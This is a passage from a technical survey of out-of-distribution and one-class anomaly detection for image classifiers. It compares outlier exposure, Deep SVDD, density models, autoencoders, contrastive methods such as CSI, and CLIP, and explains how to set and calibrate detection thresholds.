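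An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues with full-sized photographs fits this explanation. The ID data were nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, and the outliers were the remaining ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure lowered FPR95 from 73.2% to 0.04% on pictures of cars and from 50.2% to 0.2% on aircraft, but only from 60.1% to 21.1% on flowers. ImageNet's other classes include many vehicles but very few flowers. So outlier exposure can work with large images and large networks, provided that the outliers include things similar to the OOD images the classifier will meet.

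### An extra class for everything else

A more obvious way to use outliers is to train the classifier to put them in an extra class, "other". Li and colleagues tested this with a network that learned two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only if the training outliers closely resemble the ones that appear in use.

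Two classes of outliers are a very narrow sample, and training with a broader one gives less negative results. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the "other" class on OpenImages, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 18.8%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. The classifier with the extra class rarely accepted far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, though, its FPR95 was 72.0%, which is worse than the ordinary classifier's 60.4%. Li and colleagues are therefore right about near OOD, which includes their hamsters and mice, but too pessimistic about inputs that look nothing like the known classes.

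Scoring inputs by the largest probability among the known classes, instead of the probability of "other", lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 72.0% to 55.2%.

### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues also measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy on known classes when the images differ from the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, three times each, using images from 597 other classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, though not on MNIST's handwritten digits. They then tested both versions on images of the known classes from other collections and on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, snow and other corruptions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these by more than 10%.

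Accuracy probably falls because a picture with a changed appearance looks partly like an outlier, so the network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, and small errors can then change which class comes first. In theory, the correct class keeps its lead at the optimum of outlier exposure for any p above zero, so the loss of accuracy must come from how real networks learn.

Findings differ on whether training with outliers lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues found a clear drop on these images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost none for outlier exposure with OpenImages (95.1% on CIFAR-10, against 95.2% without outliers), but energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5% in their tests. Neither Bitterwolf and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested pictures with a changed appearance, so their stable figures don't rule out the damage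 Li and colleagues found.

### When to use outliers

Training with outliers is most useful when developers know what kind of stray input to expect and can collect examples of it. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a 2021 skin-disease classifier that was trained on images of additional diseases with their labels. It detected further unseen diseases much better than methods that grouped all the outliers together. Outliers also help against plainly irrelevant inputs, since training on even a general collection such as OpenImages removes most far-OOD errors on small images.

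Training with outliers is a poor choice when each unfamiliar input is likely to differ from the last, as Li and colleagues expect in autonomous driving, or when the main worry is a new class that closely resembles a known one. In the second case, training on mismatched outliers can make detection worse than training on none. Developers whose system has to handle new cameras, hospitals or weather should measure the outlier-trained classifier's accuracy under those changes before adopting it.

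For a project that uses outliers, outlier exposure or the product of p and the largest class probability is a safer starting point than fine-tuned energy, because both keep the information from the labels. If most of the ID images have no labels, the shared network with a binary output can still learn from them.

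## Building a detector from one class only

A factory may have thousands of photographs of intact screws and hardly any of damaged ones. A classifier trained only on the intact screws has a single class, so softmax assigns that class a probability of 1 whatever the logit. The cross-entropy loss is therefore always zero, and the classifier learns nothing from it.

### One output, no gradient

With a single class, the network has a single logit f(x), and softmax gives 1 for every input. The cross-entropy loss is therefore −log 1 = 0 before training begins, and its gradient with respect to the logit is also zero, so the training images never change the network.

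The energy score becomes −log exp(f(x)), which is −f(x). Its differences from image to image come from the random weights the network started with, though they make the computation seem to work. Weight decay is the only part of training that still changes those weights, and it shrinks them towards zero, which makes the scores more alike.

A yes-or-no output doesn't solve the problem. Its loss on a normal image is log(1 + exp(−f(x))), where f(x) is the logit. This loss does have a gradient, but the network can lower it by raising the logit by the same amount for every image. A constant logit of 10 gives a loss of about 0.00005 on every training image, but the network then also accepts every image it should reject.

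One-class methods therefore have to get their contrast from somewhere other than a second class. Some restrict the network, some alter the training images, and others bring in outside data through pretraining or real outliers. ("Normal" here means belonging to the training class and has nothing to do with the Gaussian distribution.)

Most of the figures below come from the same CIFAR-10 test. One of the ten classes counts as normal, and the detector trains only on its 5,000 training images. The test set has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 from the other classes. Researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the ten AUROCs.

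### A small sphere around the normal images

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a network to map all normal images close to one point. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version.

1. Run some training images through the untrained network φ and average the outputs. This average is the centre c, which stays fixed.
2. Train the network to minimise the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the normal images, plus weight decay.
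3. Score a new image by its closeness to the centre:

S(x) = −‖φ(x) − c‖²

To map the normal images close together, the network has to discard much of what varies among them. Ideally, images of other things will be mapped farther from them, but nothing in the loss requires this.

The easiest way to bring the normal images together is to map every input to the same point. If the last layer computes Wh + b, setting W to zero and b to c puts every image at the centre. The data term of the loss is then zero, its minimum, but every input gets the same score. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They prove that it is optimal if any hidden layer has a bias term (an added constant such as b), or if training can move the centre to the output the network gives when all its weights are zero.

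They therefore remove the bias terms and keep the centre away from that output. This rules out the exact solutions they identify, but a similar shortcut may remain. If one pixel is white in every training photograph, the network can use it in place of a bias term and detect little except changes in that pixel.

*Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports an average AUROC of 64.8% for Deep SVDD on the CIFAR-10 test. The score is 75.9% with ships as the normal class but only 50.8% with birds, which is practically the same as guessing.

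Removing bias terms also limits what the network can learn. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) keeps the bias terms and adds a layer trained on several classification tasks with random labels. To fit these labels, the network can't map every image to the same point and has to keep some differences between images, but random labels don't indicate which differences matter.

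Collapse is still a concern in recent work. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists it as the first weakness of Deep SVDD and proposes a maximum-margin method instead. It also criticises Deep SVDD for setting the centre and radius of the sphere by rules of thumb rather than optimising them.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) links Deep SVDD to density estimation. A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps images to points from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_z. The density it gives an image is

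log p(x) = log p_z(φ(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of φ, and its determinant measures how much φ stretches volume around x. In a uniformly scaling flow, the determinant is the same for every input, which leaves

log p(x) = −½‖φ(x)‖² + constant

Ranking images by this density is the same as ranking them by distance from a centre at zero. Training can't collapse in the same way, because squeezing all the images into one point would send the logarithm of the determinant to minus infinity.

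### Density models and simpler images

A density model needs no classes, so in principle it suits one-class data, but Glow, a normalising flow, did worse than guessing on house numbers in the earlier comparison with JEM. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with several pairs of datasets. The table gives its results for Glow in bits per dimension. This is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

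| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between the first two rows adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. The effect also persisted in flows with a constant determinant, so turning Deep SVDD into a proper density model would avoid the collapse but not this failure.

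For those constant-determinant flows, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values in the training images independently follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, the log density under the training distribution is minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. It averages −1,536 for familiar images and −384 for unfamiliar ones, and its standard deviation for familiar images is only about 39. Even a perfect model of the training density would therefore give practically every unfamiliar image a higher density than every familiar one, for an AUROC of about 0%.

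*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise notes that the problem is worst when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

In the Gaussian example, a detector could flag inputs with unusually high log densities as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test based on this idea. The test solved several of the difficult cases, but it can't flag unfamiliar images whose likelihood is ordinary.

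Another repair corrects the likelihood for each image's complexity. With all of CIFAR-10 as training data, it raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%, according to figures collected in *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020). On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, it reached only 73.6%.

### Reconstruction that works too well

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. Since the network was trained only on normal images, it should reconstruct other images less accurately.

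Here the contrast comes from the code's limited length, which is difficult to choose. Ruff and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that doesn't compress can copy every input, while one that compresses everything to a single value can do no better than output the average image.

A moderate amount of compression can fail too. Suppose the normal data are points with two equal coordinates between 0 and 1. An autoencoder can reconstruct all of them perfectly by storing the average of the two coordinates and outputting it twice. It also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. The point (0.5, 0.7) is much closer to the normal data but gets a worse score, because the autoencoder reconstructs it as (0.6, 0.6).

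Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders always have such points, at any distance from the training data. In experiments, they found the same behaviour in non-linear networks, which also sometimes reconstructed points in the gaps between groups of normal data.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, add the opposite failure. An autoencoder with too little capacity may keep only what all the normal images share, and then it reconstructs unusual but normal images badly. Their remedy alters each training image s slightly to get s̃ and lets the network reconstruct s̃ as ŝ. It then adds this loss to the ordinary one:

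d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

Here d is a distance between images. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the altered one by a margin that grows with the size of the alteration. Another version trains a second autoencoder on the codes produced by the first.

In one experiment, the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 were treated as normal. The original autoencoder had an AUROC of 86.6%. A longer code raised this to 89.3%, and the full method reached 92.9%. The second autoencoder helped detect 1s, which the first reconstructed well although it had not been trained on any.

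Yamaç and colleagues also trained detectors on sharp photographs and tested them on degraded ones. A variational autoencoder, a common probabilistic type, reconstructed strongly blurred images better than sharp ones, presumably because blurred images contain less detail. Its AUROC on blur averaged only 13%, compared with 90% for the new method. The new method was also trained on blurred copies, but not on the realistic motion blur used in the test. It scored 96% on rain and 99% on underwater images, neither of which it was trained on.

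On the CIFAR-10 test, the method reached an average AUROC of 71.7%, outperforming the other reconstruction methods in the comparison. Golan and El-Yaniv had already reached 86.0% in 2018 with a different kind of method. Yamaç and colleagues also used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so their result depends on anomalies as well as normal data.

### Turning one class into seventy-two

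Golan and El-Yaniv restore the missing classes by inventing them.

1. Define a set of transformations. They combine two flips (mirrored or not), nine shifts and four rotations into 72 transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged.
2. Apply all of them to every normal image and label each copy with the number of its transformation.
3. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with cross-entropy to predict that number.
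4. Apply all the transformations to a new image and check how well the classifier recognises them.

A simple score is the average probability of the correct answer over the k transformations:

S(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ p(j | Tⱼ(x))

Suppose a classifier has been trained to recognize four rotations of car pictures. The wheels and roof indicate which way up a car is, so the classifier's probabilities for the correct rotation might be 99%, 98%, 97% and 98%, which average to a score of 0.98. A frog lacks these features, so its probabilities might be 50%, 30%, 45% and 35%, for a score of 0.40. The published results are based on a slightly better score, which compares the full set of softmax outputs with those of normal images.

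The classifier again has several logits and a useful gradient. To lower its loss, it has to learn features of the normal class that show how an image was transformed. On larger photographs, with either cats or dogs as the normal class, the method averaged 88.8%, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 53%.

The method only works if the transformations change something the network can recognise. Suppose the normal images are close-ups of sand, which look the same in every orientation. The best a classifier can do is give each of the four rotations a probability of 25%. The loss can't fall below log 4, about 1.39, and a network can reach that value while ignoring its input, so rotation provides no more contrast than a single class does.

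Golan and El-Yaniv tested this with handwritten digits and only two transformations at a time.

| Normal digit | Unfamiliar digit | Invented classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Original and mirrored | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Original and mirrored | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | Original and shifted by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

A network trained to tell whether an image has been mirrored learns little from 8s, because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror. Training on 3s and treating 8s as the outliers solves the problem, because a mirrored 3 looks different. Replacing mirroring with a shift also solves it.

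Training on invented classes can also fail when the network can solve the task with features that don help detect outliers. For example, a network can tell which way up a face is without using its expression, which is an instance of the label blindness discussed earlier. The method also worked poorly when the normal class was very mixed. With household electrical devices from CIFAR-100 as the normal class, AUROC was 59.1%.

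### Contrast with other images and with rotated copies

CSI, the method by Tack and colleagues, treats each training image almost as a class of its own. It builds on SimCLR, the contrastive method from the earlier tests with held-out faces, cars and food. SimCLR makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of every image in a batch. For a copy with features z and its partner with features z⁺, the loss is

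−log [exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(z, z′)/τ)]

The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and the temperature τ is 0.5. The loss is a softmax cross-entropy in which the correct "class" is the partner copy. It contrasts the normal images with each other, even though they all share one label.

CSI adds rotated copies and treats them as different images. A cat on its side has to get different features from the same cat upright. A second output predicts the rotation, as in Golan and El-Yaniv's method. The basic score multiplies the similarity to the nearest training image xₘ by the length of the feature vector:

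S(x) = maxₘ cos(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ‖z(x)‖

The length helps because contrastive training tends to lengthen the features of training images. The full score sums this quantity over the four rotations and adds the network's evidence for each correct rotation.

CSI averages 94.3% AUROC on the CIFAR-10 test. Plain SimCLR with the basic score gets 87.9%, so ordinary contrastive training already provides much of the signal. Performance also depends heavily on how training uses rotated copies of the images. When Tack and colleagues trained the network to match these copies with their originals, AUROC fell to 76.5%.

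Rotation fails on textures here too. With one collection of textures as normal data and textile images as the unfamiliar ones, adding rotation made detection worse than plain SimCLR, whereas adding noise improved it. Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the transformation without any anomalies, by first training plain SimCLR and measuring the AUROC with which it separates altered images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, rotation had the highest such AUROC of the six candidates, 85.2%, and also produced the best final detector.

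The average of 94.3% hides some weak pairs of similar classes, and the result for a pair depends on which class is normal.

| Pair | First class normal | Second class normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Deer and horse | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Truck and car | 72.3% | 95.0% |

Tack and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. One possible reason is that a detector for a more varied class has to accept a wider range of images, which may include many from the neighbouring class. A system trained only on cats would therefore fail to flag many dogs, even though the method's overall average is excellent.

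### One class, many classes and labels

Tack and colleagues also ran CSI with all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data, once without labels and once with them. This is the closest available comparison of the three training situations, because the basic method and network stay the same. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last two columns use MSP as the score, and labelled CSI averages its predictions over four rotations.

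| OOD test set | CSI, no labels | Ordinary classifier | CSI with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.8 | 88.6 | 97.9 |
| LSUN, corrected | 90.3 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 93.3 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

("Corrected" refers to a fault in the widely used small versions of LSUN and ImageNet. Careless resizing had left artefacts that made them too easy to detect, and unlabelled CSI's AUROC on LSUN was 97.5% with the faulty images.)

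CSI without labels beats an ordinary labelled classifier on all four sets, so training on a good self-supervised task can work better than ordinary training with labels. Adding labels to CSI helps on every set except SVHN.

Labels make a larger difference when the normal data are 30 ImageNet classes. Averaged over eight OOD sets, AUROC was 89.9% for CSI without labels, 90.1% for an ordinary classifier and 95.0% for CSI with labels. On scenes from Places365, labels raised CSI's AUROC from 78.3% to 94.0%. These gains may not come entirely from training with labels, though, because the score changes as well.

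The one-class result of 94.3% is higher than the 89.2% that CSI gets without labels when it trains on all ten classes and CIFAR-100 is unfamiliar. Both the familiar and the unfamiliar images differ between the tests, so the gap doesn't show that learning from one class is easier. With cars as the normal class, most of the unfamiliar images show animals, and CSI separates cars from each kind of animal with an AUROC of at least 99.7%. A detector trained on all ten classes has to accept cars, frogs and ships but reject buses from CIFAR-100.

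A fair comparison would test two detectors on the same images, for example with cats as familiar and dogs as unfamiliar. One detector would be trained on cats alone, and the other on cats and several other labelled classes.

Results from the same CIFAR-10 test are not always comparable either. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that fits a boundary around the raw pixels, has an average AUROC of 58.8% in Tack and colleagues' table and 62.0% in Golan and El-Yaniv's. Golan and El-Yaniv deliberately chose the settings that worked best on the test data. GOAD, another method based on transformations, fell from a published 88.2% to 85.1% when Tack and colleagues ran it on their own network. Deep SVDD's 64.8% comes from a much smaller, older type of network than CSI's, so the difference between them isn't entirely due to the objective.

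### What pretrained features bring with them

The simplest strong detector, DN2, applies the nearest-neighbour score to features from a network trained on ImageNet and needs no training on the normal class. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) lists an average AUROC of 92.5% for DN2 on the CIFAR-10 test. PANDA, which fine-tunes such a network using the Deep SVDD loss with precautions against collapse, reaches 96.2%.

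They also tested CLIP without using any normal images at all. They only gave it the name of the normal class. For each image, CLIP compares the caption "a photo of a cat", say, with "a photo of something". If a and b are the image's cosine similarities to these two captions, the anomaly score is

exp(100b) / (exp(100a) + exp(100b))

Similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 give an anomaly score of 5%, and swapping them gives 95%. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98.5%.

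This is an excellent result, but it can't show that one class is enough to learn from, because the detector learned nothing from the normal class. The contrast between classes came from pretraining. CLIP had been trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which presumably included plenty of cats, dogs and trucks. ImageNet also includes labelled dogs, cats and trucks, so DN2 and PANDA start with features that separate many of the classes the test treats as unfamiliar.

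Liznerski and colleagues call this use of pretrained models questionable for the same reason. They also cite a check by CLIP's developers, who removed images that overlapped with various test sets and found little change in accuracy on average. But that check concerns duplicate images, and a model can learn to recognize trucks without training on the particular trucks in the test.

This matters less if the unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary objects covered by the model's pretraining. The risk comes with images unlike those used in pretraining. On handwritten digits, CLIP's AUROC was 59.0%, compared with 97.6% for Deep SVDD, which was trained only on images of the normal digit.

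### Real outliers, and how few can be enough

Outliers also provide the missing contrast. Liznerski and colleagues compared two ways to use them. One is an ordinary binary classifier that separates normal images from outliers. The other, hypersphere classification, extends Deep SVDD with the centre at zero:

- loss on a normal image: ‖φ(x)‖²
- loss on an outlier: −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

An outlier at a squared distance of 4 from the centre adds 0.02 to the loss, and one at 0.1 adds 2.35. The loss is infinite for an outlier at the centre, so mapping every image there is now the worst solution instead of the best. Without outliers, the loss is the same as Deep SVDD's.

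With a large supply of outliers, the binary classifier and hypersphere classification perform almost equally well. They reached 96.1% and 95.9% on CIFAR-10, and 97.7% and 97.3% on the 30 ImageNet classes, where CSI reached 91.6%.

More surprisingly, few outliers were necessary. On the ImageNet classes, the binary classifier overtook CSI with about 256 random outliers. With very few outliers, hypersphere classification did better than the binary classifier, because it still pulls the normal images together when the outliers provide little information. The binary classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

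Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the number of outliers to one. For each normal class, they searched for the picture that gave the best result and the one that gave the worst. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, worst | Ten ImageNet classes, best | Ten ImageNet classes, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere classification | 77.7 | 43.3 | 79.3 | 39.2 |
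| Binary classifier | 69.9 | 31.6 | 75.5 | 26.3 |

One well-chosen picture can be enough for a usable detector. For hypersphere classification, the best single picture worked about as well as 32 random ones. However, the search selected it using the test results, which nobody building a real detector could do, and a bad choice makes the detector worse than guessing.

A few outliers are enough here partly because the test is favourable. The normal images show one kind of object, while both the unfamiliar images and the outliers are ordinary photographs. When Liznerski and colleagues made all but one of the classes normal, both methods needed many more outliers. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, the number of random photographs made little difference, because they don't teach a network what such defects look like. Hypersphere classification reached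 about 70% there and the binary classifier 66%, while a detector by Roth and colleagues that uses pretrained features reached about 99%.

The next table puts the main results on the CIFAR-10 test side by side.

| Detector | Source of contrast | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Restrictions on the network | 64.8% |
| Autoencoder by Yamaç and colleagues | Limited code and altered copies | 71.7% |
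| Golan and El-Yaniv | 72 transformations | 86.0% |
| CSI | Other normal images and rotated copies | 94.3% |
| DN2 | ImageNet pretraining | 92.5% |
| PANDA | ImageNet pretraining | 96.2% |
| Binary classifier | Outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images | 96.1% |
| CLIP, no training images | Captioned pictures and the class name | 98.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers | Captioned pictures and outliers | 99.6% |

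CSI is the best of the detectors that learned only from images of the normal class and altered copies of them. It still depends on the researchers' knowledge that a rotated cat is unusual, which did not come from the images.

### Many classes without labels

Treating a collection of unlabelled photographs as a single class ignores the different kinds of object it may contain. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) interprets Deep SVDD as clustering with a single cluster, and the obvious alternative is to use several clusters.

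Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, let a clustering algorithm invent the classes.

1. Learn features from the unlabelled images with SimCLR and find each image's nearest neighbours.
2. Train a classifier to sort the images into K clusters of about equal size, so that neighbours usually end up in the same cluster. Then refine the clusters by further training on the classifier's own predictions.
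3. Use each image's cluster as its pseudo-label. Take a separate pretrained network and fine-tune it with cross-entropy to predict the pseudo-labels.
4. Average the network's weights over the five passes through the data, since no anomalies are available to show which pass was best.
5. Score a new image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest training image.

The third step is ordinary multi-class training. If the clusters match the real classes, the network learns much the same features as it would from human labels.

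With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, nearest-neighbour distances in the original features of a large ResNet gave an AUROC of 86.5%. Fine-tuning on the pseudo-labels raised it to 93.3%. When the pseudo-labels came from k-means, a much simpler clustering algorithm, fine-tuning raised it to only 87.3%, so the quality of the clusters matters a lot.

A pretrained transformer reached 96.7% with pseudo-labels, while a similar method with true labels had reached 98.4%. About 88% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and the wrong ones seem to have lowered the score only slightly. But the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which may have included many of the CIFAR-100 classes.

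The evidence is weaker without pretraining. Clustering CIFAR-10 from scratch and using the resulting features gave 90.2% on CIFAR-100, one point above CSI, but only 94.3% on SVHN, compared with 99.8% for CSI.

The number of clusters need not match the number of classes exactly. On the 30 ImageNet classes, with birds as the unfamiliar images, AUROC was 99.1% with 10 clusters, 98.3% with 20 and 98.9% with 30, compared with 93.8% without fine-tuning. Classes of uneven size are more of a problem, because the algorithm tries to make the clusters equally large. Cohen and colleagues also expect difficulties with fine distinctions and with images that have no single object in the middle. The clusters may then follow the background or lighting, and fine-tuning would teach the network to separate images by those features.

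They prefer nearest neighbours to the Mahalanobis distance for scoring, because a few wrong pseudo-labels can distort a cluster's covariance but hardly affect the distance to the nearest image.

### When the normal data contain anomalies

All of these methods assume that the training images are normal. A factory archive may include a few images of defective parts that no one noticed, and a detector trained on them learns to accept those defects.

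*BAAF* (2026) first removes likely anomalies from the training set. It finds them using several copies of a one-class detector, each trained on a different random sample of the data. This relies on the anomalies being rare and different from one another, so that most copies never learn to accept a particular kind. It can't be expected to remove a defect that appears in a large share of the archive. The method works with many existing one-class detectors and was tested on three collections of industrial images.

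### Choosing by the available data

The guide below is for images. If reliable class labels exist, it is usually better to use them. Liznerski and colleagues note that one-class methods typically do worse than detectors that can use labels.

| What you have | Try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One class of objects with a usual way up, no outside data | CSI with rotation | Misses very similar classes, such as dogs for a detector trained on cats |
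| One class without a usual way up, such as textures | Contrastive learning with noise or another alteration that plain SimCLR can detect | The alteration may not resemble the real anomalies |
| One class and a network pretrained on similar images | Nearest-neighbour distance in its features | Pretraining may have ignored the details that matter |
| Only the name of a common kind of object | CLIP | Poor on unusual images, such as handwritten digits |
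| One class and up to a few dozen relevant outliers | Hypersphere classification | A badly chosen outlier can make it worse than guessing |
| One class and hundreds of relevant outliers or more | A binary classifier | Learns little about anomalies unlike the outliers |
| Many unlabelled classes of similar size | Pseudo-labels from clustering, then nearest-neighbour distance | Clusters may follow the background instead of the objects |
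| Normal data that may contain anomalies | A filter such as BAAF, then one of the methods above | Can't remove anomalies that are common |

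## Setting the threshold and testing before use

Flagging inputs as OOD requires a threshold on the score, and benchmark results give little help in choosing one. AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, and FPR95 uses one that wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, which may be too many for an application. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the usual metrics for neglecting the choice of threshold and propose a metric that penalises poor separation between ID and OOD scores.

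### From calibration images to a threshold

1. Before training, set aside two groups of ID images, one for calibration and one for the final test. Pictures of the same object or patient should stay in the same group.
2. Choose the share of familiar inputs that the system may flag by mistake. This false-alarm rate depends on how many flags people can review and how much harm a missed input would do.
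3. Choose the score and its settings without looking at the final test data.
4. Compute the score of every calibration image and read off the threshold.
5. Freeze the classifier, the image processing, the score and the threshold.
6. Run the frozen system on the ID test images and on unfamiliar inputs that played no part in any earlier choice. If the results lead to a change, the next version needs a new test set.

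Calibration images must not come from the training set. Because the network was fitted to its training images, it usually gives them lower energies than new images of the same classes. A threshold based on the training images would therefore flag too many of these new images as out-of-distribution.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives a standard rule for step 4. Sort the N calibration energies from lowest to highest and, for a false-alarm rate α, take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. Suppose nine images have these energies:

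−12.4, −11.8, −11.1, −10.6, −9.9, −9.2, −8.5, −7.3, −4.0

For a false-alarm rate of 20%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest calibration energy, −7.3, and the detector flags any input with a higher energy. It flags only one of the nine calibration images, or 11%, but the expected rate on new familiar images is 20%. This is because the energy of a new familiar image is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps around the nine calibration energies, and two of those gaps lie above −7.3. A false-alarm rate of 5% would require the tenth-lowest of nine energies, which doesn't exist, so that rate needs at least 19 calibration images.

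The 20% is an average over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn. With one particular set, the true rate can be higher or lower, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives its exact distribution, a Beta distribution that depends only on N and α. For a target of 5%, it implies these ranges:

| Calibration images | False-alarm rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
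| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the prediction with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house numbers each. The false-alarm rates varied around their 10% target almost exactly as the formula predicts.

If exceeding the target false-alarm rate would be harmful, the threshold can be set as in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), which keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the ordinary threshold is the 50th highest energy. Being 90% sure of staying below 5% requires the 41st highest, which lowers the expected rate to 4.1% and lets a few more unfamiliar inputs through.

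All these guarantees assume that the familiar inputs seen in use come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A new camera or a different mix of classes can break that assumption.

### One threshold or one per class

A threshold that flags 5% of familiar images overall may flag hardly any from one class and a large share of another. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured this for the energy score. With a single threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-100 classifier accepted only 83.8% of images in its worst class and an ImageNet classifier only 69.7%, while other classes had every image accepted.

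The overall false-alarm rate therefore changes with the mix of classes. Suppose the detector flags 3% of cats and 13% of dogs. If 80% of the pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, it flags 5% of all pictures. If 80% show dogs, it flags 11%, even though the individual cats and dogs look no less familiar than before.

The remedy is to group the calibration images by predicted class and calculate a threshold for each group. A new image then gets the threshold for its predicted class. This brought the acceptance rate of every CIFAR-100 class to between 93.9% and 95.0%. These rates were almost certainly measured on the same images used to set the thresholds, because with about 100 images per class, the rates would vary more on new data.

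Class-specific thresholds can also make detection worse. They reduced the share of OOD images that the energy score missed from 73% to 71% for the CIFAR-100 classifier but raised it from 58% to 66% for the ImageNet classifier.

ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If each class has its own threshold with a 5% false-alarm target, the same Beta formula puts the true rate between 0.5% and 10.6% in 95% of cases. Classes with so few examples are probably better off sharing a threshold, while classes with several hundred can have their own.

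### How often an alarm is right

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs may still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector's FPR95 is 33%, the figure Liu and colleagues reported for energy on CIFAR-10. The detector catches 67 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495. Only 67 of its 562 alarms, or 12%, are correct.

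In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, d the share of them that the detector flags, and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

The first four rows below keep the same detector and threshold and change only π. The last two make the threshold stricter, with invented but plausible values of d.

| OOD share | False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Correct alarms |
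|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 67% | 506 | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 67% | 562 | 12% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 1,120 | 60% |
| 50% | 5% | 67% | 3,600 | 93% |
| 1% | 1% | 40% | 139 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% | 25 | 60% |

Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 unfamiliar inputs at the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, and lowering it means missing more unfamiliar inputs.

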